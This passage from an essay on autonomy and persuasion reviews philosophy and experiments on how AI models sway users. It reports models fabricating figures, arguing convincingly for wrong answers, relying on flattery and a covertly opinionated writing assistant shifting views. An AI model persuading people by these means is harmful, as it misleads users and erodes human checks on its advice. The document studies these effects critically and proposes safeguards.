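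Aristotle answered a similar argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, though he may not have had Gorgias in mind. He held that an act is compelled only when its cause is external and the agent "contributes nothing". He argued that if attractive things compelled people, every act would be compelled, because people do everything for the sake of such things. Echeñique develops the reply by pointing out that how alarming spears are, unlike how round a shield is, depends partly on the soldier. A brave soldier may see the danger and stay. Similarly, the analyst could be swayed by the table of repeat purchases only because she thinks loyal customers matter.

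Futter (2011), in *Gorgias and the Psychology of Persuasion*, distinguishes being persuaded *that* something is so from being persuaded *to* do something. A hearer might be unable to disbelieve a speech and still act voluntarily. Helen could have been unable to doubt that Paris loved her and still have chosen to board the ship. Similarly, the analyst who couldn't help agreeing once she had rerun the numbers could still have asked her firm for another week.

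Gorgias's defence of Helen also undermines itself, because if speech compels, an audience that acquits her after hearing him has not judged her case. He may have noticed this, since he ends by calling the speech a diversion for himself. But he was right that speech has most power over people who have no other source of information. Helen was in a worse position if she could learn about Troy only from Paris than if she could also have asked a Trojan merchant, even if Paris used the same words.

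### What relational accounts require

Philosophers who hold relational accounts of autonomy have developed this point about position. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar helped popularize the approach with *Relational Autonomy*, a collection of feminist essays they edited in 2000. They argued that people learn to govern themselves through relationships, and that some relationships damage this ability, so we shouldn't picture the autonomous person as someone who needs nobody. A woman may stop trusting her own opinions, for example, if her family has always mocked them.

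Marina Oshana makes the stronger claim that being in another person's power is itself a lack of autonomy, whatever it does to one's mind. In one of her examples, a man freely chooses to become a slave and is content with his choice. He would pass Frankfurt's test because he endorses his situation on reflection. Oshana denies that he is autonomous, because he can now do what he wants only with his master's permission. Among other things, she requires that a person have a real range of options and be able to pursue values that differ from those of people with authority over her, without serious reprisal. Mackenzie's later work adds that a person must regard herself as entitled to decide and to answer for her decisions, which is difficult if nobody else treats her that way.

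These ideas suggest that a person taking advice needs other sources of advice, the ability to leave the conversation, and standing to contest what she hears. Having standing means that her objections can change something and don't count against her.

Oshana writes about a person's life as a whole, so this application goes beyond her own claims. It also faces an objection, because a slave who looks at the clouds and concludes that it will rain has made his own judgment about the weather. The requirements are more plausible if they apply only to the matter under discussion. They would then cast doubt on the slave's opinion of a distant war if his master controlled all his news of it.

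### An interlocutor with nothing at stake

In a Gulf Times commentary, Esposito, Entsminger and Tse (2024) describe two ways in which a person and a persuasive chatbot are unequal. First, the chatbot risks nothing by arguing, while a person who changes her mind may lose money or a friend. Second, persuasion is not reciprocal. They think a user has very little chance of changing a lasting belief in the chatbot, though she may get it to concede a point in one conversation.

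The analyst has other sources of advice, including the accounts, the interviews and her colleagues. (A colleague who puts the question to the same model is not really another source.) She can also leave the conversation more easily than a meeting with her boss, because closing the window offends no one. But her standing to contest the advice is weaker. If she convinced a colleague that the store managers' worries were serious, he would give different advice to the next person who asked. If she gets the same concession from the model, another analyst who opens a new chat will probably still get the original recommendation.

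But a lack of reciprocity can't be enough to stop a conclusion from being one's own. A textbook can't be persuaded and risks nothing, yet nobody thinks its readers are in its power, and many doctors rarely change their minds because of what a patient argues. The model differs from the textbook because it answers each objection, and from the doctor because it gives up almost nothing by answering. A colleague who defended A all evening would be giving up his time and risking his reputation, so the analyst would have some reason to think he believed in it.

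This imbalance can exist even when the model argues no better than a person, because a model doesn't need to sleep, which gives it an advantage in a long argument. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, cites recent research suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. He accepts that some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown but still sees ethical, epistemological and political reasons for concern.

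Institutions can make the imbalance much worse. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, discuss NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. A doctor who knows the painkillers were for a pet has a good reason to disregard the warning. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even prosecution. They can disagree with the system in private, but they have very little standing to contest it.

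The balance of power between the analyst and the model is the same in all four versions of her story. If it alone determined whether a conclusion was her own, either all four conclusions would be hers or none would, and it would be strange to say that the convinced analyst's conclusion wasn't hers when she had checked it against the company's own records. The weaker, causal claim is more plausible. An unequal exchange makes a person more likely to end up worn down or misled, and outside sources help her only if she uses them. A firm that sees only the chat logs therefore has good reason to care about the balance of power, although it can't tell from that balance which of its analysts made up their own minds.

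### Why a persuasive case is hard to find

The person who assembles an argument also has a different task from the person who hears it. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, describes the difference mathematically. In his model, a persuader knows a set of facts and wants a hearer to believe a claim E with a probability of at least p. He can report any selection R of the facts, and the hearer then updates her belief by the ordinary rule of probability:

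P(E given R) = P(E and every fact in R) / P(every fact in R)

The persuader's problem is whether any selection brings this figure up to p.

It is a hard problem because each fact can change what the others mean. Suppose there are eight equally likely possibilities about the two brands, and A is the better investment in four of them. Learning that A's sales are flat leaves three possibilities, with A better in only one. Learning that A has closed a third of its shops leaves a different set of three, again with A better in one. Either fact alone lowers the analyst's confidence in A from a half to a third. But only one possibility fits both facts, and in that one A is better because its remaining shops now sell 50% more on average than its shops did before, so an analyst who knows both facts is certain that A is the better investment.

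The persuader therefore can't rank the facts and report the best ones. With 30 facts there are more than a billion possible selections, and each extra fact doubles the number. Wojtowicz claims that the problem is *NP-complete*, which means a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such way exists.

His published proof has a gap, but the result still holds. He tries to show that a fast method for persuasion would also solve "exact cover", a known hard puzzle that involves choosing sets from a list so that every item is in exactly one chosen set. His translation of the puzzle ensures only that no item is in *all* the chosen sets. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pass that test, although each number appears in two of them. Using another hard puzzle, "set cover", fixes the proof. Suppose each fact rules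 out several ways the claim could be false and one way it could be true. With suitable probabilities, the persuader succeeds only if he can find a small enough group of facts that together rule out all the ways the claim could be false that the full list of facts rules out. Deciding whether such a group exists is the set cover problem, which is also NP-complete.

The result helps explain why a model's argument could move an analyst who already had the same accounts in front of her, but it doesn't show that there is anything wrong with being moved. Wojtowicz himself compares persuasion with mathematical proof, which is also easier to check than to find, and a student who follows Euclid benefits from that difference. However, one omitted fact can reverse an argument from probabilities, whereas nothing the student learns later can undo Euclid's proof. The analyst can quickly confirm that the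 facts she received favour A, but she can't tell from those facts alone whether the model left out others that favour B.

Wojtowicz's hearer believes every fact she is told and updates on it correctly, but she does not ask why she is hearing these facts and not others. His persuader can predict how she will respond. Selecting which facts to tell her is hard in the worst case, but he points out that some selections are easy. If the facts are independent measurements and the claim is that their average is high, the persuader can report the highest ones. The difficulty applies to machines too, since the number of selections grows just as fast for a computer. A language model can produce many attempts with little computation, but it doesn't search through every selection of facts in the way the theorem describes. Wojtowicz's model does not cover the misled analyst's case, because a persuader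 who makes up a figure does not need to search.

### Refusing to be outargued

Someone who knows she is dealing with a better arguer can decline to change her mind even when she cannot answer the argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", an essay first published in 2013. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. Other unorthodox writers were almost as persuasive, and their theories contradicted each other. He concluded that in this field his sense of being convinced was no evidence that a theory was true, and he went back to believing the professional historians.

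His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a person finds false arguments on some subject as convincing as true ones, how convincing she finds an argument is no evidence for its conclusion. The analyst could check whether this is true of her by opening a new chat and asking the model to argue for B. If that case seems equally strong to her, the strength of the first one was little evidence about the brands.

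She would still have reason to take the recalculated margin seriously, because she can check it in a spreadsheet and it doesn't depend on how well the model writes. The refusal makes most sense for the parts of a case she can't check. It also means she has to rely on something else. Alexander could turn to the historians, but no profession has an agreed view of brand A, so the analyst would have to fall back on her earlier preference or her manager's.

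The drawback is that she will refuse true arguments as well as false ones. If A really was the better investment, an analyst who dismissed the case for it would lose her firm money. The policy also protects whatever a person believed first, including beliefs she picked up from a worse arguer. A man who has joined a cult could use it to ignore his sister's arguments for leaving. Alexander acknowledges this drawback, and he is glad that some people keep following arguments to strange conclusions, because they are the ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

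An analyst who refuses keeps her own conclusion, but she may not have judged the new argument at all. If her manager asks why she stayed with B, she can honestly say that she could not answer the case for A and would not have been able to tell if it was wrong. This answer would have helped the worn-down analyst most, because she seems to have assumed she had to win the argument or agree. She could have stopped arguing and still recommended B, or told her manager she was undecided.

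### The machine as part of one's own thinking

All of this treats the model as another party. If it is instead part of the analyst's own thinking, there is no other party to have power over her. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, allows for this possibility. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he learns. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, whereas Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

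They don't think everything a person consults becomes part of her mind. Otto's notebook is a constant in his life, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They are less sure that this last condition is necessary, since people may have acquired some beliefs without ever considering them.

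A model on the analyst's phone could meet the first two conditions. It does not meet the third while she is arguing with it, because Otto doesn't dispute the museum address in his notebook. The analyst who defers to the model comes closest, since she accepts its recommendation on trust, but she doesn't meet the fourth condition because the model's reasons are new to her and she can't have endorsed them before. If that condition is necessary, she is not thinking *with* the model. If it isn't, she may be, but then her agreement can't serve as an independent check on the model, just as Otto can't check his notebook by reading it again.

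Clark and Chalmers also allow that another person could play the notebook's part, for example in an unusually close couple. But if Otto's publisher paid for entries recommending its own books, Otto would have good reason to stop treating the notebook as his memory. An advocate's job is to supply support for one side, whether or not the person has any use for it. The convinced analyst's spreadsheet is a much better candidate for part of her thinking, because she chose the calculation and it would have given her whatever answer followed from the numbers.

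### Decision support that leaves skill intact

If a tool leaves a person able to judge for herself, it matters less whether the tool extends her mind. Buijsman and colleagues study domain-specific autonomy, their term for self-government within an area of skill such as diagnosis or investment. A person must be competent to make informed judgments in that area, and the values that guide her there must be authentically hers. This requires at least that she could become aware of changes in those values. They do not object to all dependence. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better programs with help.

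Competence includes knowing when to distrust one's tools. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during a scan knows that the image will be poor. AI systems usually give no such signal, so their users go on relying on them when they ought to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues report that the explanations current techniques provide do not help users to reject wrong outputs or accept correct ones more often. Those techniques are different from a chat model's arguments, but the finding is a reason not to assume that reading an AI's reasons makes a reviewer more discerning.

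Skill can also fade. In one study, financial professionals reported that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers and about how to do their work unaided. Buijsman and colleagues therefore suggest regular practice without the system. They also suggest warnings when a case is unlike those the system learned from, and some deliberate friction, such as a pause that prompts the user to reflect.

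Their most useful proposal is about how to divide the work. People do badly when their main job is to correct a machine doing the same task. In another study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 per cent when a language model wrote the first draft. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, by contrast, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. This arrangement found more cancers and took less work than the usual one with two radiologists, and the radiologist still used all her own skills.

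A model that defends its recommendation fails most of these conditions. It works on the same decision as the analyst and leaves her to find its mistakes. When she becomes suspicious, it gives her more reasons to be confident instead of a warning. Buijsman and colleagues also suggest that systems should adapt to each user's values, but this might only make an advocate harder to resist.

The analyst's firm could have her write down her recommendation and reasons before opening the chat, while the model prepares its own from the same accounts. The software could mark every figure that has no source in those documents, which would have exposed the 60 per cent figure in the version where she was misled. A pause might have helped the worn-down analyst, though extra warnings to read late in the evening probably wouldn't have. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence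 on how well warnings and friction work.

Independent work also doesn't settle what to do when the two recommendations differ. In the screening trial, a disagreement led to further tests that could show who was right. No such test exists for clothing brands, and if the analyst has to resolve the disagreement by talking to the model, the analyst is again exposed to its arguments. The firm would do better to give both memos to a colleague who wasn't part of the chat.

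## What moves people when an AI argues with them

If the analyst is kept away from the model's arguments, she may miss some good ones. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how such arguments change people's minds. If users mostly weigh what an AI tells them, they resemble the convinced analyst, whose conclusion is her own on almost any view. If they accept a case because it is long, or because they can't keep up with it, they are closer to the deferring or worn-down analyst. Researchers can't directly observe why someone accepts an argument, but they can vary how much an AI writes, how it writes, or whether it argues for the truth, and then measure how much opinions change.

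### AI against champion debaters

Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and a debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). But in the paper's own four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 and covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

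In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. A computer assigned the persuader at random, and participants weren't told whether it was a person or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns. The researchers measured how many percentage points average agreement shifted compared with a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

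The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to some of the best debaters in the world.

| Human persuaders | Their shift against the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
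| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, practised on real participants, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI still moved people about 50% further than they did. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no human persuader who did better than the AI average.

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. Many of those who switched after talking to the AI had probably been only mildly opposed, because the AI shifted opinions by only about 13 points on average.

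The fourth experiment tested whether people would also act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Giving away part of a small bonus is a modest sacrifice, but it is stronger evidence of persuasion than a rating on a scale.

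### The same contest at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap, first by improving the debaters and then by restricting the AI.

Forty-three debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points. (Its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. The 4.6 in the table comes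 from pooling three experiments.)

The restricted AI wrote replies of about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error under two points either way. The AI without these limits did 4.2 points better than the restricted version.

When limited to 55 words, AI did about as well as a coached champion. Its lead came from writing more and writing faster, since it should have kept some of that lead if it had been choosing better arguments or understanding its audience better. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Testing long replies that arrive after a minute and a half would help separate the two effects.

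Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasion depends on the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far each group moved people. That figure is based on group averages, so it doesn't mean a single person's response could be predicted as well. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by little more than half as much.

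It is unclear how the claims persuade people. The researchers suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, the reader responds to reasons, as the convinced analyst does, but in the third she is closer to the deferring analyst, because she is impressed by how much can be said for brand A. The researchers also consider whether long, rapid messages leave people too little time to think of objections, but they doubt it because opinions changed that way usually fade faster than these did. All of these explanations predict that more claims will persuade people more, so the experiment can't show which is right.

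The study also provides little evidence about whether people give in because an AI wears them down. Participants could leave after the second exchange, and they had no memo to finish that evening. Conversations with the restricted AI lasted as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so the AI's advantage didn't come from prolonging the argument. Nothing in the study resembled the escalation in the BCG exercise.

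### More claims and less accuracy

The idea that claims matter came from an earlier and larger project. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on psychological techniques did less well, and some, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

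Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, the data were compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

Another result from the same project suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a scoring system to predict which replies would change someone's mind, and had it pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only a little over one claim per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a seventh of the gain. Most of it must have come from something else about the chosen replies, such as their relevance or wording.

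The project's most worrying finding, from a check of 466,769 claims, is that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A model told to keep supplying facts will presumably run out of good ones, and may then produce figures like the misled analyst's 60 per cent.

Inaccuracy didn't seem to weaken the argument much either. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants given a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones. They were responding to reasons, but seemed largely unable to tell which of those reasons were false.

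A higher density of claims may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave several newer models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 17 percentage points when told simply to persuade, but by only 13 when told to use information. The instruction improved the other three models' results by less than two points each. The study covered only two issues, and an instruction to use information doesn't guarantee that a model will make more claims or better ones. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that facts persuade equally well whichever model presents them.

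### Explanations written to persuade

The political experiments had no correct opinion to reach, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people who changed their minds had judged well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers. They also kept the explanations roughly equal in length while varying how forcefully they were argued, which helps to separate the effect of style from that of length.

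The study's 320 participants each judged 20 cases. Some read a student's details and decided whether he had passed a class, and others judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each case, the participants learned the correct answer.

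People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. A mildly persuasive explanation had a similar effect, though the evidence for it was weaker. An extremely persuasive version, full of exaggerated language, added nothing further and may have put people off. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

People relied more on a mostly correct AI without becoming more accurate, apparently because much of the extra agreement came when the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to ignore it, and those who read explanations were worse at this. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so somebody should repeat it before relying on it. A simple explanation is that a model can write a sensible paragraph for either answer, so a person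 who was rightly suspicious of a prediction may lose that suspicion after reading the case for it.

This matters more to the analyst's firm than the political results do, because a human reviewer's job is to check recommendations. It suggests that a calm explanation, without a salesman's style, may be enough to weaken that check. But the participants saw only one explanation per case and couldn't argue with it, so the experiment didn't test what effect a second or third reply would have had.

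### People who did not budge

Some people ignore an AI that disagrees with them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI's response to their reasoning. They became more confident when the AI agreed, but their confidence did not fall significantly when it disagreed. Participants it disagreed with thought the AI was machine-like and bad at understanding emotions, and they were less interested in using it for such conversations again.

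The Michigan participants read a single response, whereas those in the political studies had a conversation. That probably explains some of the difference, but not all of it. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message without a conversation, and it still moved them about seven points.

The subject probably matters more. An AI arguing about the minimum wage can bring up prices, employment and other countries' experience, much of it new to the reader. It has far fewer facts to offer someone deciding whether to forgive her partner, and she knows more than it does about what she can live with. The studies also measured different things, and people can become more sympathetic to the other side without feeling less sure of their choice. Gadget gives no figure for the change in confidence, so confidence may have fallen by too little for the study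 to detect.

People can still be persuaded on questions of value. In the moral-advice experiments by Landes and colleagues, a few sentences from an AI shifted people's answers to everyday dilemmas. People may be easier to persuade about selling a laptop to an uncle than about infidelity. The analyst's question falls between politics and romance, since she has plenty of figures to argue about but no formula for weighing them, so she is probably more open to persuasion than the Michigan participants were.

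### Whether persuasion follows the truth

How AI persuades people would matter less if it could convince them only of true things. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Thomas Costello and others in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but they also cite a later paper in which AI convinced people to believe such theories.

AI can persuade people of both true and false claims, but it may still be better at one than the other. Testing this requires having it defend true and false answers to the same kind of question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using 30 short problems in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered all 30, then discussed five with an adviser that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the last of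 the five, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

Being right didn't help the AI persuade people who were unsure of their answer. In the first experiment, it won them over 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. But it was more persuasive when right in the opening conversations of the first two experiments, which were about answers that participants had given with high confidence. There it succeeded 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Gorgias thought that knowledge would protect a listener from being swayed by speech. These results partly support him, although confidence isn't the same as knowledge and many of the confident answers were wrong.

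A later experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants assigned to argue a side. On the final question, the humans succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33 per cent when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively, so its advantage was larger when arguing for the wrong answer. This would be expected if people struggle to build a good case for something false and models do not. But the comparison was too small to rule out chance, and GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans'.

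To test whether these people deferred to the AI or followed its reasons, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare hint that named the supposed answer. The participants had answered the final question correctly and were on average 95 per cent sure of their answer, and the AI always argued for the wrong one. The hint changed their answer 17 per cent of the time, and a conversation did so 42 per cent of the time. Most of the AI's success therefore depended on something in the conversation other than being told an answer. In the moral-advice studies, by contrast, a plain recommendation worked almost as well as one with reasons, perhaps because a physics problem offers more material for argument. But the AI may not always have changed people's answers by giving reasons. Of the strategies the researchers identified in the transcripts, flattery was most closely associated with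 success.

The experiments showed no sign that people gave in because the argument went on too long. Longer conversations were slightly less persuasive in one experiment, and length made no difference in another. This is weak evidence that people aren't worn down, because stubborn people also argue for longer, and every conversation had to end within five minutes, while the worn-down analyst's lasted an evening.

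### How much a convincing case is worth

A person who knows that an AI can argue well for either side still has to decide how far to change her mind. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that brand A is the better investment. She asks a model to argue for A, knowing that she finds its arguments convincing 90 per cent of the time when its claim is true and 80 per cent of the time when its claim is false. The model then gives her an argument she finds convincing.

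Imagine 100 claims like this one. Thirty are true, and the model argues convincingly for 27 of them. Seventy are false, and it argues convincingly for 56 of those. She has therefore met one of 83 convincing cases, of which 27 are true:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 / 0.83, or about 33 per cent

Being convinced should have raised her confidence by only three points. The increase depends on how much more often she meets a convincing case for a true claim than for a false one, and here the two rates are almost the same. A more eloquent model could make things worse by raising the rate for false claims towards the rate for true ones.

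Now suppose that she can check the case against something the model did not write, such as the company's records. The check exposes many of the false cases, so that only 30 per cent of false claims come with an argument that convinces her and survives it, while the figure for true claims remains 90 per cent. Of the 70 false claims, 21 now get through instead of 56:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.27 / 0.48, or about 56 per cent

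Checking the margin and the repeat purchases did not improve the argument, but it made the argument much stronger evidence, so the convinced analyst could reasonably change her recommendation. An analyst who found the same replies just as convincing but checked nothing should have changed her view only slightly.

The invented percentages are plausible. If GPT-5's rates on the final question, 78 and 63 per cent, applied to the analyst, her 30 per cent would rise only to about 35. With the human advisers' rates, 65 and 33 per cent, it would rise to about 46. By these figures, being convinced by an ordinary person would be better evidence than being convinced by GPT-5, because ordinary people less often convince others of false claims.

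The same series of experiments also varied whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked people out of a correct answer 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that had been right four times, a difference that could have been due to chance. With feedback, the AI that had been wrong talked people out of a correct answer only 21 per cent of the time.

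But feedback made people *more* vulnerable to the AI that had been right. After four good answers, it persuaded 67 per cent of them to give up a correct answer. They had checked its record, found it excellent, and then trusted it the one time it was wrong. Anyone who defers to an adviser because of its track record runs this risk, even if she has examined the record herself. She could test the claim in front of her by checking the company's records, whereas checking earlier advice only supports trust in the adviser.

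Tools for checking individual claims might help more. McVerry (2026) reports in a Penn State University article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it gave them wrong information. The researchers, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. But scepticism is useful only if it falls mainly on false claims. A tool that made people doubt everything equally would lower both percentages in the analyst's calculation and leave her no better informed.

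### Adding an opposing advocate

In all of these experiments, people heard from one persuader at a time. Courts usually hear both sides, and the analyst could also ask a second model to argue for B. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the second model is also convincing 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong, and that each model's success doesn't depend on the other's. Whichever option is better, one model is right and the other is wrong, so the chance that both convince her is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Hearing two convincing cases should therefore return her estimate to exactly 30 per cent.

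That is useful if the first case had persuaded her much more than it should have, but it doesn't tell her which brand to choose. She learns more if only one case convinces her. If the case for A convinces her and the case for B doesn't, her confidence in A should rise to about 49 per cent, but with advocates this skilful that would happen only about one time in nine.

A second model can help more by answering the first model's case than by making a separate one. If the reply from the model arguing for B included a challenge to the source of the 60 per cent figure, the analyst could check the company's records and find that the figure is 35. She would then not have to judge which model argued better on that point. Where records can't provide the answer, such as on how much the store managers' worries should count, the second model might only give her more to read.

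## Whether people can tell what moved them, and whether the change lasts

The analyst has no records of why she changed her mind, though she can look up how many of brand A's customers come back. Several of the views discussed earlier depend on what she would say about the change. On an endorsement account, it matters whether she stands by her conclusion when she looks back, and under Christman's condition, it matters whether she would have resisted the process that produced it. What she says is good evidence only if she can tell what influenced her.

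### The reasons people give afterwards

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour wrongly. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, and so are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

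In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the switches, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

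It also happens with political opinions. In experiments published in 2018, Thomas Strandberg and others secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals, and a week later their opinions had still moved towards the false answers. The shift was larger among people whom the researchers had asked to argue for those answers. The analyst's next task after the chat is to write a memo defending A, which could strengthen her belief in A, whatever first produced that belief.

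These experiments show that people can be wrong about what caused a choice, but they may still have good reasons for what they believe. The convinced analyst may be wrong to think that the model's compliment had no effect on her, but her spreadsheet still supports A. Mistaken self-reports are therefore a smaller problem for Hieronymi's account, which depends on a person's reasons, than for accounts that require her to review how she came to hold her belief. The stockings experiment is also an extreme case, because the stockings were identical and the shoppers had no true difference to cite.

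### Advice about a runaway trolley

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, tested whether people could tell how much an AI's advice had affected them. They first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued for either side depending on how they worded the question. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Some participants judged whether it was right to divert the trolley towards one person, and others whether it was right to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. The advice affected judgments in both dilemmas, even when participants knew it came from a chatbot. In the bridge case, it reversed the majority view.

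Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Most of them could have been right, although Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, seems to imply otherwise by contrasting this figure with the measured effect. Suppose 50 people in 100 would approve of the sacrifice without advice, 60 after reading an argument for it, and 40 after reading an argument against it. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, each argument changed only ten people's answers, and the other 90 could truthfully say it had made no difference.

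The better evidence is what people said they would have answered without advice. These answers leaned towards whichever argument they had read. Participants were assigned an argument at random, so the answers should have been about the same in both groups if people could discount the advice. Some participants must therefore have been wrong about what they would have thought, though the experiment can't show which ones. Participants were also readier to suspect an effect on others than on themselves, since only 67 per cent thought that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

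The result needs some caution because Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 recruits, excluding everyone who could not correctly identify the adviser and the advice afterwards. If one version of the advice was easier to remember, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the advice they received.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied an assistant that offers to finish the user's sentences, an influence that is harder to notice than a paragraph of advice. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the others had an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour or criticise social media. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue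 the assistant's side as those writing alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

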